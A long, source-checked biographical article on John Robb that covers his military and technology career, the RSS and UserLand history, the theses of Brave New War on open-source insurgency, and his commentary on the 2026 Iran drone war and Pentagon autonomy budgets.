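# John Robb: from Air Force special operations to Global Guerrillas

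## Air Force service, Yale and the technology business, 1985 to 2004

John Robb is an American writer on war, politics and technology, known mainly for the blog Global Guerrillas and the book *Brave New War* (2007). Both deal with small, loosely connected groups that fight states by attacking the networks those states depend on. Before that he flew for US special operations, analysed the early commercial internet and helped to run two software companies, and his later writing draws on all three. Most public information about those years comes from Robb himself, often decades afterwards, so the dates, job titles and claims to have been first need checking against what other people wrote at the time.

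### Military service and Yale

Robb graduated from the US Air Force Academy in 1985 with a bachelor's degree in astronautical (spacecraft) engineering and finished pilot training in 1986. He told Matt Devost in OODA Loop's *John Robb on the Early Internet, Frameworks to Drive Decision Making* that he then flew the C-130 transport aircraft for a couple of years and spent five more in special operations, in a "tier-one counter-terrorism unit". He resigned his commission in August 1992, only about six years after finishing pilot training, so one of the two postings must have been shorter than he remembers.

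"Tier one" is an informal American label for the few units that take on the most sensitive national missions, such as hostage rescue and raids on terrorist groups. The best known are the Army's Delta Force and the Navy's SEAL Team Six. On The Great Simplification, Nate Hagens's podcast about energy and society, Robb described his five years as "Tier One Special Ops with Delta and Seal Team 6". Since he was an Air Force pilot, this most likely means that he flew and planned missions alongside those units, not that he belonged to either. His own biography says that he planned, flew and commanded missions in El Salvador, Colombia, Panama, Egypt and Turkey. Robb is the only source for the unit, the missions and the countries, which is common for this kind of service because the military publishes little about it.

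Robb left the Air Force as a captain. Any account that calls him a major is probably wrong, because he had served about seven years and Air Force officers then normally waited ten or more for promotion to major.

When Devost asked what carried over into business, Robb talked about supervision. A regular Air Force crew calls in before take-off, after take-off, en route and after landing. Special operations crews worked with far less control, and he says that nobody in the regular military "is given an aircraft and a bunch of cash" and sent off to get something done. He thinks this taught him to look at things as an outsider, which suited the internet companies of 1995 to 1997, most of which were trying to break into an established trade. The explanation is tidy and he gave it some 25 years later, but it fits the jobs he chose.

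After leaving the Air Force, Robb first went to Yale, he says, "to kind of reboot". In 1995 he received a master's in public and private management, which Yale's management school awarded instead of an MBA until the end of the 1990s. Robb calls the degree an MBA.

### Boyd's OODA loop

Much of Robb's later writing relies on a model by another Air Force officer, John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot who turned to military theory. Boyd's OODA loop treats decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of what has been observed, drawing on experience, training, culture and habit. Each action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. A side that completes the cycle faster than its opponent, without losing accuracy, leaves the opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. Robb later applied this idea to Donald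 Trump's habit of changing the subject every other day, which he said kept critics from putting together an answer before the topic moved. He stresses orientation more than speed, however, and told OODA Loop that it is "the key to OODA", because a wrong picture of the world spoils every later step, however quickly it is taken. He calls it an orientation crisis when events contradict what training and organisation have led people to expect. His remedy is to run many small trials, build on whichever works, and find a new framework for interpreting the news.

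### Forrester Research, 1995 to 1997

He traces that habit of building frameworks to his first civilian job. Forrester Research, a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that sells technology reports to companies, hired him in June 1995, though he had no background in corporate computing. His first report, "Internet Computing", came out that December, edited by Forrester's chief executive, George Colony. He became a senior analyst in January 1996, and he led the launch of the firm's first research service about the internet.

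Robb recalls that executives in those years could see that the internet mattered but had no idea what to do about it. Things were moving too fast for a seventy-page study to help. He instead offered a small set of categories, which he calls "pigeonholes", so that readers could sort each piece of news as it arrived, get unstuck and act.

"Navigation Hubs" is Robb's own favourite example. The report argued that search and directory sites would become the centres of the web, and that anyone with content to sell would need a place inside them to make money. Robb ranked the candidates, with Yahoo at the top. This described the business well for several years. Publishers paid such sites for placement, and Robb says that some companies gained a foothold by making deals with Yahoo and its rivals. Google, founded in 1998, later replaced Yahoo as the usual starting point, and social networks then took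 a large share of the traffic, but the sites that direct visitors still have a good deal of power over those who make the content.

How much foresight this took depends on the date, which Robb misremembers. He told OODA Loop that he wrote the report in early 1995, just before the portals went public, but Forrester had not yet hired him. Biographical summaries date the report to the summer of 1996, after Yahoo went public that April. If the later date is right, investors had already backed the portals when "Navigation Hubs" appeared, and Robb's contribution was to explain to content companies what the portals meant for them.

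"Personal Broadcast Networks", from the autumn of 1996, was the bolder forecast. It described software that would let ordinary people broadcast their own writing, pictures and video, and subscribe to other people's broadcasts. That is a fair description of blogs, podcasts, YouTube and Twitter, written when most homes with internet access used a telephone modem. Others were also talking about broadcasting over the internet. According to *Web RSS (Syndication) History*, a chronology of the field, *Business Week* announced an age of "Webcasting" on its cover in February 1997, a few months after Robb's report, amid excitement over companies such as PointCast and Marimba that delivered material straight to users' screens. That bubble had burst by July 1999. PointCast mostly carried established news organisations, whereas Robb expected private individuals to do the broadcasting, and that part of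 his forecast held up. He seems not to have foreseen that a few very large companies would own the networks and choose what each subscriber sees. Summaries of his career add that Forrester gave him its "Best Research" award in 1997 and built its annual conference around the idea, but they cite no source from the time for either claim.

Robb's claim to have been the first internet analyst varies in scope. He told OODA Loop that he was Forrester's first, which is credible given his role in starting its internet service. He told The Great Simplification that he was the first anywhere, then immediately narrowed this to the first, he thinks, who "got paid" and whom the press quoted. The speaker's biography for *The Future of Warfare*, a talk at the US Naval Postgraduate School's Center for Homeland Defense and Security (CHDS), calls him the "first professional Internet analyst (likely global)".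 The global claim rests only on Robb's word, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that firms such as Jupiter Communications were already selling research on online services when he arrived at Forrester. The evidence supports little more than that he was an early and much-quoted internet analyst.

### Gomez

In 1997 Robb left to found Gomez Advisors, later called Gomez, with Julio Gomez and Alex Stein. The company began by scoring online stockbrokers so that people opening an account could compare them. Robb and a colleague, Dann Sheridan, then built a system to measure how well the brokers' and banks' sites worked.

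It did this from the outside, as a customer would. Monitoring servers in 54 cities on six continents, connected through 23 internet backbones (the long-distance networks that carry traffic between providers), checked every five minutes whether the transaction systems of firms such as Fidelity and JP Morgan were available, and reported the results in real time. Testing from many locations helped show where a fault lay. If a site failed from everywhere, the fault was probably at the bank, but if it failed only from one city or over one backbone, the problem was somewhere in between, where the bank's own engineers, testing from inside the building, would never have seen it. The business channel CNBC showed the results for a while as an "online broker weather report". These details circulate without a contemporary source and may well come from Robb.

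The sale is better supported, since the trade press reported at the time that the software company Compuware bought Gomez in 2009 for $295 million. Robb gave that figure to OODA Loop and rounded it to about $300 million for Hagens. The CHDS biography gives $275 million, which is probably a mistake. The exact date Robb left Gomez is not public, but he was working at UserLand by 2001, so other people had run Gomez for about eight years before the sale. As a founder, he can reasonably mention the sale, but the price is weak evidence of what he himself had built by the time he left.

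### UserLand and Radio

UserLand Software, a company in Millbrae, California, always had fewer than ten employees. Dave Winer, a programmer and one of the first bloggers, had founded it in 1988. Robb says he went there to build what he had described at Forrester. He usually gives the year as 2001, but at a conference in June 2003 he said he had joined on seeing "the concept of blogging three years ago", which could mean 2000.

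The product that came closest to his report was Radio UserLand. UserLand already had a service that collected news from many sites and a program, Manila, for editing a website through a browser. *UserLand Software*, an encyclopaedia article archived in 2009, describes Radio as a combination of the two at a lower price. It worked like this:

1. The user installed Radio on a Windows or Macintosh computer. It ran there as a small web server, and the user worked with it through an ordinary browser.
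2. The user typed an entry and pressed a button. Radio kept a copy on the user's own disk and uploaded the finished page to a public server, where the site had its own address.
3. Alongside the page, Radio produced an RSS file. RSS is a web format that lets readers subscribe to a site and receive its new items automatically. The file itself is a plain list of recent entries, with titles and links, in a form that other programs can read.
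4. A news reader inside Radio regularly fetched the RSS files of all the sites the user had subscribed to, and put whatever was new on a single page.
5. The user could quote one of those items in a new entry, which then went out to that user's own subscribers.

Every reader could also be a publisher, and items could pass from person to person without an editor or a central site deciding where they went. UserLand Software's package cost $39.95, including hosting, according to *The Web's Typewriter* (2002), the press release for version 8.0.

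Robb was particularly interested in selling this to organisations. He started an online discussion group on "K-Logs", weblogs for sharing knowledge at work. At the end of 2001 he proposed K-Logs to users of an IBM business computer: each expert would keep a Radio weblog, a central site would link to them all and run feeds by subject, and customers would subscribe to the subjects they cared about. In *Weblog Business Strategies 2003 IX* (2003), a rough transcript of the June 2003 conference, he lists DuPont, Nokia, Intel, Apple, Caltech and Harvard as customers. Another panellist, Tim Appnel, predicted that blogging tools would fade into the background. Robb disagreed, saying that people recognise a weblog when they see it, as they do email, and that a recognisable interface gives a product staying power. Both were partly right, since weblogs are still around but most people's public posting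 moved to social networks, where nobody thinks about the tool.

Robb now goes much further. He told The Great Simplification that his company had "the first social networks", and that Twitter and Facebook look much like what it had in 2001. Radio did give users a stream of short items from people they had chosen to follow. But SixDegrees had offered profiles and lists of friends in 1997, and LiveJournal, which opened in 1999, already let members read their friends' posts on one page. Radio added openness by letting users subscribe to any site with an RSS file, on anyone's server. This openness also made it different from Facebook.

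### Where RSS came from

Robb told OODA Loop, "We did the first RSS," but Netscape, the browser company, released the first version, according to *Web RSS (Syndication) History*, whose compiler corrected it with comments from Winer among others. Winer proposed his own format for news items, scriptingNews, in December 1997. Netscape launched RSS 0.9, written by its employee Dan Libby, in March 1999. Winer objected that it carried headlines but no text. In July 1999 Netscape issued version 0.91, which included elements of Winer's format, and then lost interest. UserLand continued alone with version 0.92 in December 2000, the same month that a rival group published an incompatible RSS 1.0.

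All of that happened before 2001, and the Netscape release came more than a year before the earliest date for Robb's arrival. UserLand claimed less at the time than Robb does now. UserLand Software's press release for the first version of Radio, *Radio UserLand brings powerful Internet publishing to desktop users* (2001), describes RSS as "co-developed by UserLand and Netscape". That is fair, if anything a little generous to UserLand, whose main contribution was to keep the format going after Netscape dropped it and to provide software that used it. Robb was there for an important part of this work, including RSS 2.0, which Winer proposed in August 2002. He helped spread RSS, but the CHDS biography credits him with helping to invent it by counting him among the inventors of social networking, with "RSS, podcasts, etc." in brackets.

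### The New York Times agreement

Part of that spread was a deal with *The New York Times*. Summaries of Robb's career say that he signed it in 2003 with Martin Nisenholtz, who ran the newspaper's digital business, and that it made the *Times* the first major publication to use RSS. Accounts written at the time contradict both the date and the claim that the *Times* was first.

The *Times* feeds existed by the autumn of 2002. *csmonitor.com offers syndication feeds* (2002), a post by the web journalist Adrian Holovaty, was about *The Christian Science Monitor*, which had just put its entire contents into a single feed open to anyone. Winer commented on the post on 28 October 2002 that the *Times* "syndicates everything in RSS". Holovaty replied that, as far as he knew, the official feeds were only for Radio users and covered particular topics rather than the whole paper. When UserLand released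 Radio in March 2001, it was already advertising news from Wired News, Salon, CNN and Reuters, among others.

The restriction to Radio users annoyed people, some of whom saw it as an attempt to lock readers into one company's product. Rogers Cadenhead, who wrote a handbook to Radio, defended the deal in *UserLand Feeds My Interest in New York Times*. He pointed out that the *Times* had produced similar feeds since 1998, presumably for business partners such as the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*. The paper eventually shut those feeds off after a member of the public found and shared the address. Cadenhead guessed that partly open access was the best UserLand could get. He believed the *Times* had never before offered such feeds directly to readers, and the deal was a first only in that sense. It brought a prominent newspaper, after four years of reluctance, into a format that mostly served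 bloggers and technology sites.

### Title and departure

Robb says he was UserLand's chief executive, Hagens introduces him as its chief operating officer, and other summaries list him as president from 2001 and chief executive in 2003. The January 2002 press release still lists Winer as chief executive. Robb signed his email "President and COO" in December 2001, and *Weblog Business Strategies 2003 IX* records him introducing himself with the same titles on 9 June 2003. He left the company four weeks later, so if he was ever formally chief executive, it was for less than a month. Winer had by then become a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center, which studies the internet and society, so Robb may well have been running the company day to day. That would explain why bloggers who wrote about his exit called him the CEO.

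On 7 July 2003 Robb announced on his weblog that he no longer worked at UserLand. He wrote that the terms were still unsettled and that he would give no details until they were, "if ever" (*John Robb's departure from UserLand*). Winer replied the same day that the departure was part of a larger transition that the company had not been ready to announce, and that "John surprised us by writing about his departure on his weblog" (quoted in Willison 2003, *John Robb leaves UserLand*). A blog post of the following day, *What is going on with Userland?* (2003), reported Winer as saying that UserLand needed a chief executive and a new management team. Neither side seems to have explained the break in public.

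Robb's weblog then disappeared from UserLand's server, and nearly five hundred pages went with it. Rick Klau, who had started blogging because of Robb, was upset. His *Into the ether…* (2003) noted that Winer had complained only the month before when *The New York Times* began charging for its archive and broke everyone's links. Klau assumed that Winer had removed the pages but acknowledged that someone else might have. Another blogger, in *the great bit bucket in the sky* (2003), thought nobody knew who had removed them and wondered whether Robb had done it himself. Within about two weeks Robb was writing again at a new address, and Willison's *You can’t keep a good man down* (2003) repeated the rule Robb had drawn from the loss, which was never to publish a weblog on a domain you don't control.

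Robb also claimed that "we open-sourced" RSS. Later the same month, on 18 July, Simmons (2003) reported in *RSS Spec Moves to Berkman, Advisory Board Formed* that UserLand had handed the RSS 2.0 specification to the Berkman Center, which now offered it under a licence that let anyone copy and adapt it. Brent Simmons was well placed to know, since he sat on the new three-member advisory board with Winer and the journalist Jon Udell. The Berkman Center (2003) quoted on its site a columnist who praised UserLand for giving up control when it could have tried a "proprietary land grab". UserLand did give the format away, but the announcement came eleven days after Robb's news, and he had no seat on the board. He may have helped prepare the transfer, but nothing published at the time connects him with it.

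UserLand did not prosper afterwards. Winer sold his majority interest in 2004. Cadenhead had expected a larger company to buy the firm, but he later described in *UserLand Software's Shrinking Role in Blogging* how competitors such as WordPress overtook it with more frequent releases. The Radio service closed at the end of 2009. In his parting note, Robb promised more work on K-Logs and on a new venture, the Weblog Network. He has since also mentioned a printing company and social-networking software for the military, without giving dates. By 2004 he had a new weblog, Global Guerrillas, about the war in Iraq.

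## The Global Guerrillas blog and Brave New War

Robb dates the start of Global Guerrillas to 2003, but most summaries of his career give 2004, which is better supported. The web address of a post about al-Qaeda's strategy dates from May 2004. That July, Rick Klau, who had been very upset when Robb's UserLand pages vanished, recommended the blog in *global guerillas* (2004) and mentioned that Robb was already working on a book. Robb may be including the personal weblog he restarted after leaving UserLand.

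Robb built the new blog on TypePad, a hosting company, at an address TypePad owned. This broke the rule he had drawn from the UserLand episode only months earlier. When TypePad closed at the end of September 2025, the original pages went offline. Readers now depend on copies in the Internet Archive and on the long passages that other bloggers quoted. Robb's current newsletter has the same name and uses an address owned by Substack.

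### From software to the insurgency

American forces toppled Saddam Hussein in April 2003, and within months they faced attacks from many groups that had no common leader and often disliked one another. Robb thought he recognised the pattern from the software business. On 24 September 2004 he published "The Bazaar's Open Source Platform". *Iraqi Insurgency, Open Source, and the Bazaar* (Crawford, 2006) quotes its opening at length. Robb asked how small and potentially hostile networks could combine to fight a war, and called the answer the bazaar.

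The word comes from Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, as Shukla (2004) pointed out a month later in *Open Source Bazaar Model of Terrorism*. Raymond compared programs that a small team builds in private, like a cathedral, with open-source programs such as Linux, whose code anyone may read, copy and improve. Open-source warfare is Robb's term for a war fought this second way, by many small independent groups that share methods and a broad aim but have no common command. The military technology blog Defense Tech was already crediting him with the term in August 2005, in *"Open Source" Insurgents Rise* (2005), so encyclopaedia entries that say he coined it in his 2007 book are wrong.

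Robb reached a much larger audience that October, when *The New York Times* ran his op-ed *The Open-Source War*. He argued that the American military would probably fail to out-innovate the insurgents, because new techniques spread across Iraq faster than a bureaucracy could respond. As evidence, he contrasted the rapid improvement of homemade bombs with the Pentagon's trouble supplying enough body armour. The remaining option was an open-source counterinsurgency, in which Washington would give up on the state's monopoly of violence and let Shiite and Kurdish militias do much of the fighting. Robb did not like this option. He expected it to produce enough controlled chaos for the administration to claim victory and leave, but Iraqis would suffer horribly and the militias might last for decades.

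### The argument of the book

Wiley published *Brave New War: The Next Stage of Terrorism and the End of Globalization* in April 2007. The argument is a chain.

Robb's argument starts with superempowerment, the idea that cheap technology lets one person or a small group do more than before. A band of insurgents can now buy communications, weapons and technical knowledge that only a state could once afford. At the extreme, Robb imagines a single person who declares war on the world and wins.

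Such a group is still weak if it fights soldiers, so Robb expects it to attack networks instead. He calls this systems disruption, which means striking critical points of a network, such as an energy system, so that the damage far exceeds the cost of the attack. He calls such a point a systempunkt, after the German military term Schwerpunkt, the place where an army concentrates its effort. In a passage from the book that Lind (2007) quotes in *Brave New War*, Robb writes that damage to infrastructure interrupts a flow, leading to shortages and financial loss, while damage to a market frightens traders, who then do much of the harm themselves. Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine who reviewed the book for Small Wars Journal in *Global Guerrillas* (2007), adds that the attackers prefer partial disruption to outright destruction, because a long series of moderate losses drains a government and discredits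 it without provoking an overwhelming response.

The last link in the argument is that an open-source insurgency can survive the death of a commander, because it has no single organisation that would fall apart without him. When one group tries something, others copy it if it works and avoid it if it fails, without needing orders. *David Brooks Writes of "Brave New War" and the Open Source Insurgency* excerpts a *New York Times* column in which Brooks put the number of groups in Iraq at between 70 and 100 and concluded that trying to remove the insurgency's leaders was pointless.

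The book's political implications make it gloomy. Classic insurgents want to take over the state, so they need popular support, which a government can compete for with elections and services. Joyner (2007), in a *Washington Examiner* review also titled *Brave New War*, explains that Robb's guerrillas do not want the state and only need to keep the government from delivering essential services. They can then run their own affairs in the space that opens up. The government meanwhile makes things worse by spending billions guarding whatever was hit last.

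### What a pipeline attack costs

Robb's best-known example is an attack on an oil pipeline in southern Iraq in the summer of 2004. He estimates in the book that it cost the attackers $2,000 and Iraq $500 million in lost exports, a return of 250,000 to one.

Both figures overstate the attackers' return. The $2,000 covers one successful attack and leaves out the failures. If nine attempts failed for each success, the ratio would fall to 25,000 to 1. The $500 million is the value of oil that stayed in the ground, which Iraq could still sell later, so the actual loss was the delay, the repairs and whatever the government could not pay for in the meantime. Even the full $500 million was about 3 percent of the roughly $17 billion Iraq earned from oil that year.

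Even if Robb were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the attack would still have cost a tiny fraction of the damage it did. But that ratio only shows how cheaply someone can do damage. Whether the damage changes the outcome of a war depends on how large it is compared with what the victim can bear, and on how often the attackers can repeat such attacks.

### Where the software analogy strains

The analogy works best for the spread of techniques. Insurgents copied one another quickly and without permission, and the internet helped. The analogy is weaker in several other respects.

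Open-source projects usually have someone in charge of the product. Thousands of people propose changes to Linux, but Linus Torvalds and a group of maintainers decide which ones go in, and everyone then uses the same improved program. Iraq's insurgents had no maintainer and no common product, and one group's contributions could destroy another's because the groups wanted incompatible things. In *New War and the Threat to Globalization* (Joyner, 2007), an interview about the book, Robb conceded that groups in an open-source insurgency tend to cancel out each other's political goals, since none is big enough to dictate to the rest. This way of fighting can therefore wreck a government but has great difficulty replacing it.

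Copying a method of attack is also harder than copying software. A programmer can duplicate code perfectly with almost no effort, but a bomb-maker needs materials and practice, and may die while learning. Publishing a method also reveals it to the enemy.

Robb himself wrote in October 2004 about "guerrilla entrepreneurs" in Iraq who lived on money from former Baathists, Saddam's relatives and Saudi donors, according to *INSURGENTS = ENTREPRENEURS?* (2004), another Defense Tech post. This resembles a market for hired violence more than a community of volunteers, and when a market has only a few rich customers, removing one matters. Even the online network that Defense Tech offered as an example of open-source war existed to support one leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, and waited for the latest posting from his only official spokesman.

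### Resilient communities

Robb had set out his answer a year before the book, in "Power to the People", an article in the March 2006 issue of the business magazine *Fast Company*. He argued that the national security system would fail to protect people from systems disruption and that they would start buying their own protection. The rich and large corporations would go first, using private security firms and transport. The middle class would follow by forming "armored suburbs" with their own generators, communications and trained police auxiliaries. People who could afford neither would get what was left of the public system.

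He presented this more as a forecast than as a recommendation. From it he developed his recommendation, the resilient community, a locality that produces its own essentials and can withstand the failure of larger systems. It stays connected to the outside world and trades with it, but a blackout three states away does not leave it without water. Robb favours rooftop solar panels, local farming and homes within walking distance of work. He gave Joyner two reasons for preferring this to a stronger state. First, local capacity helps against shocks from pandemics, climate change and oil shortages as well as from terrorists. Second, he doubted that governments would ever agree on a strong set of international rules, or that anyone had a "state-in-a-box" to install where a state had collapsed.

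This is the thinnest part of the book, and friendly readers said so. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor whose book *An Army of Davids* celebrates the same technologies, wrote in *City Journal* that Robb gives scant help to readers who accept his message and want to know where to start. He noted that a critic might expect a rushed switch to solar and wind power to cause more disruption than terrorists could. He also pointed to an academic literature on how ordinary people respond to disasters, which Robb could have used. When Joyner raised the lack of detail, Robb answered that no single solution would work against unpredictable events and that he was not going to tell everybody in the world what to do. That answer is consistent with his theory, but it doesn't address cost. A town that duplicates its power, food and water supply pays for the duplicates every year, even when nothing fails, and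 the *Fast Company* article had already predicted who would be unable to pay.

Robb told Joyner that a sequel on resilient communities would be "lots of fun", but he never published one. He wrote about the subject on his blog instead, and later ran a website with practical advice on local food, energy and water.

### Reviews and objections

Professional writers on war praised the book. Hoffman called it a rather brilliant synthesis of existing ideas and recommended it without reservation. Brooks found it "fast, thought-sparking". Noah Shachtman, the founder of Defense Tech, who by then edited *Wired*'s military blog, wrote that for years nobody had understood America's enemies better than Robb. The bookseller Powell's quotes similar praise from Thomas Barnett in *Esquire*. Barnett's endorsement carries more weight than most because he and Robb had argued online for years about Barnett's belief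 that rich countries could reduce disorder by drawing failing states into the global economy. Chet Richards, a former associate of John Boyd, also stressed the book's importance in a review. Many of these writers already shared Robb's starting point, so their praise is better evidence that he had expressed a common view well than that the view was right.

Brooks warned that if the insurgents won in Iraq, every bad actor on earth would study their techniques. In Outside the Beltway's *Insurgent Advantage*, Joyner replied that on Robb's account they would do so anyway, and would evolve into something new if they lost. The same post mentions several bloggers who found Robb's whole thesis obvious, at least as Brooks had summarised it.

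Critics repeatedly complained that Robb's ideas were not new. The blog post *A Few Thoughts on Brave New War* (2010) describes some of the material as very old wine in shiny high-tech bottles. Crawford had noticed in 2006 how much it resembled Bruce Sterling's science fiction novel *Islands in the Net*. In January 2011, readers of Small Wars Journal argued about whether the uprising in Tunisia was open-source warfare. A commenter called Dayuhan objected that people had applied the term to so many conflicts that it no longer helped anyone understand a particular one. Another, who described himself as a fan of the model, admitted that he found it useful only as a description. A government cannot learn what the fighters want, or which of them might settle, just from knowing that a war is "open source".

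William Lind raised the most substantial objection. Lind helped originate "fourth-generation warfare", the idea that states are losing their monopoly on war to other groups, and he agreed with most of the book. But he suspected that Robb's Air Force background had misled him about systems disruption. Lind pointed out that air forces have long hoped to win wars by bombing critical points, such as the German ball-bearing plants the Americans attacked in the Second World War. This seldom works, because the enemy reroutes, repairs and draws on spare capacity, and because people at war put up with hardships they would never accept in peacetime. Reynolds made the same point independently.

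The best reply to Lind is that Robb's guerrillas need to achieve much less than a bomber force does. They want to keep a weak government from functioning, or to convince a distant power that a war is no longer worth the money, rather than to make an industrial nation surrender. Germany was fighting for its existence, while the United States could leave Iraq whenever it chose. This answers Lind for occupations and fragile states, but it does not defend the book's larger claim that such attacks could bankrupt the United States or end globalisation.

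### Events after 2007

Robb finished the book before the American "surge" of 2007, when Washington sent more troops to Iraq and paid Sunni tribesmen and former insurgents to fight al-Qaeda. Violence then fell sharply. Robb had correctly predicted that the Americans would turn to irregular local allies, though he had named the Shiites and Kurds, and that militias would outlast the war. But an opponent could divide an insurgency of dozens of independent groups and buy off some of them. The group that came back strongest, Islamic State, had a leader and a bureaucracy and was intent on having a state. By 2014 it was collecting taxes and running courts.

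Attacks on energy systems have a mixed record. Robb told Joyner in 2007 that oil would have reached $100 a barrel if al-Qaeda's attack on the Saudi processing plant at Abqaiq the year before had succeeded. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit Abqaiq and briefly halted about half of Saudi production. The price of oil rose by around 15 percent in a day but returned to its earlier level within weeks because the Saudis repaired the plant and sold oil from storage. That recovery favours Lind, as does the fact that Ukraine has kept fighting even though Russia, which has far more resources than any guerrilla group, has bombed its power grid since October 2022.

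"Common Ecology Quantifies Human Insurgency", a 2009 study in *Nature*, gives some support to the book's account of how insurgents organise. Juan Camilo Bohorquez and colleagues found that the size and timing of attacks followed similar statistical patterns in different insurgencies. They reproduced these patterns with a model in which many small groups keep forming, merging and breaking up. The fit is suggestive, but other processes can produce the same kind of distribution.

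### The Iran war of 2026

At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed much of its leadership. Iran answered with drones and missiles against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the region's oil. In *Drone Deterrence* (2026), published in his newsletter on 20 March, Robb argued that this was the war his book had described.

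The argument follows the original chain of reasoning. In the fuller text preserved in P2P Foundation's *John Robb on the Distributed Drone Deterrence Strategy Practiced by Iran*, he says that Iran gained leverage by investing in drones, knowing that it would quickly lose its ships and aircraft. Its position beside the strait let it multiply the damage by stopping more than 10 million barrels of oil a day and stranding over 3,000 ships. It had also scattered its command, factories and stockpiles across mountainous country, so the Americans could not suppress the attacks even with complete control of the air.

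Robb then concludes, in an argument that was not in the book, that a weaker country with drones can deter a stronger one almost as if it had nuclear weapons. He bases this on the exchange that began on 18 March, when Israel bombed processing facilities at Iran's South Pars gas field. The next day Iran hit Qatar's gas export complex at Ras Laffan, which Qatar says cut its export capacity by 17 percent for three to five years. Washington threatened Iran in public and, Robb says, pressed Israel in private to leave such targets alone.

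Other accounts confirm the main events. Wise (2026), in *We’re in a New Kind of War*, reported on 11 March that the closure had sent oil prices soaring and that the United Arab Emirates had shut its huge Ruwais refinery after an Iranian strike. Drones made up about 71 percent of recorded strikes on the Gulf states in the first week, according to Zakaria in *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, and the Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days.

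Some of Robb's other claims are weaker. He wrote on 1 April that drone attacks were doing tens of billions of dollars of damage a day to the world economy. Ten million barrels at $100 each is $1 billion, so nearly all the damage would have to be knock-on losses, and $20 billion a day would be about 6 percent of world output. He also counts ballistic missiles as drones. RUSI, a British defence institute, separates drones from missiles and from loitering munitions, which fly to a target and explode on it, because they have different uses and pose different threats. The distinction matters because ballistic missiles are neither cheap nor available to small groups. In July, Robb wrote in *Drone Hedgehogs* (2026) that Iran had "undisputed control" of the strait. A month later, in *The Great Powers Respond* (2026), he made the more modest claim that the position was a stalemate.

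His first reaction to the war is harder to reconcile with the theory. On 1 March, in "The Disruption Doctrine", Robb wrote that the United States had adopted systems disruption. He said its leaders had realised that killing or capturing a few senior people could collapse a state, and he judged the method cheap, safe and repeatable. By 1 April, his list of the American military's mistakes included expecting Iran to collapse. He changed his mind quickly and in public, as his advice about orientation requires. But if the same theory can explain both an American victory on 1 March and an Iranian success on 20 March, the outcome is only weak evidence for it.

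Iran's success is also doubtful evidence for a theory about small groups. Robb, restating the book's thesis in 2026, says it covered everything from terrorists to "small states". But the publisher's 2007 description refers to small, ad hoc bands, and Iran has some 90 million people. Robb himself estimates that it builds 80,000 to 120,000 drones a year, with Chinese parts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* offers an explanation that fits states better. It calls the change "precise mass", the use of accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons in very large numbers, and notes that the Americans opened the war with a cheap drone copied from an Iranian one.

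This objection doesn't affect the first two links of Robb's chain, because a cheap weapon and a vulnerable network work the same way whoever is attacking. The third link doesn't carry over, because Iran dispersed its forces on purpose and in advance, under a government that could direct them. John Waters, a retired American fighter pilot, told Wise that the Iranians "had a plan all along". Deterrence depends on that kind of control because, as Robb notes, it requires reassurance, a believable promise that the attacks will stop if the other side holds back. Nobody could have made that promise for the 70 to 100 groups in Iraq.

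The Houthis of Yemen are a closer test. They are not a recognised state, and from late 2023 they used drones and missiles to drive much of the world's container traffic away from the Red Sea, at little cost to themselves. But they govern a large part of Yemen, receive weapons from Iran and have leaders who could agree in May 2025 to stop attacking American ships.

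## Work for the Joint Chiefs and testimony to the Senate

Robb says he tried to prepare the American military for autonomous weapons ten years before the Iran war. These weapons can carry out some or all of their task without a person directing each step. In "Embracing Autonomy", a newsletter post of 25 April 2026, he writes that in 2016 he worked as an outside expert for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking American officer. His job was to write a concept paper on how drones and similar machines would change war. Robb seems to be the only public source for the paper. In 2021 he testified to a Senate subcommittee about who should own personal data, and the Senate published a transcript of the hearing.

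### The 2016 concept paper

Robb says he explained in the paper what autonomy is, how it would change warfare, and what it would mean for command structures, training and weapons development. No copy seems to be public, so nobody outside the Pentagon can check how accurate his forecasts have been.

By Robb's account, the paper died of "a thousand revisions" rather than any outright attack. People without technical training told him it was science fiction, while those with training said such weapons would be impossible to build or of little use. Others worried that a passage would annoy a particular general or threaten an expensive weapons programme, or thought the paper too advanced for the Pentagon. Many treated the word "autonomy" as heresy because they took it to mean that humans would no longer be central to war, which Robb denies.

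The revisions are plausible, since the Joint Staff routinely sends its concepts to the armed services for comment. The claim of heresy is harder to reconcile with what senior officials were doing at the time. The Pentagon had issued a directive called "Autonomy in Weapon Systems" in 2012. Garamone reported in *Vice Chairman* that General Paul Selva, the vice chairman, spoke publicly in January 2016 about the "Terminator Conundrum", his name for the problem of machines that can decide to kill. If Robb did meet this resistance, it probably came from lower-ranking officials.

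The Joint Staff was also working on its own concept. Hank Lutz, a Marine officer, put publishing it first among his team's tasks in his April 2015 slides, *Joint Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*. In March 2016, he presented its central idea in *Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and the Joint Force*, which was that by 2035 American forces would use teams of humans and machines "in a wide variety of combinations". One of the concept's three precepts was to use autonomy as a "key enabler".

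The subject and the year fit Robb's account, but neither set of slides mentions him. The project was under way by April 2015 and its main ideas were on slides by March 2016, so if he worked on it in 2016, he probably joined after serving officers had started it. He may just as well have written a separate paper for the chairman.

### The money for autonomous warfare

Robb wrote the post because he thought the Pentagon had gone from timidly exploring autonomous warfare to chaotically embracing it "nearly overnight". As evidence, he cited the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which he put at $225 million in fiscal 2026, with $54.6 billion requested for 2027.

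The figures are right, but the percentage is misleading. DefenseScoop (2026), a trade publication, found $225.9 million and "up to $54.6 billion" in a Pentagon budget document, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) has the same numbers. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together $53.6 billion for all unmanned efforts, including procurement, training and maintenance, so Robb was comparing one small office with something close to the military's whole drone budget. The Pentagon had asked for about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems the year before. If the two categories are comparable, the real increase was still very large, at roughly fourfold.

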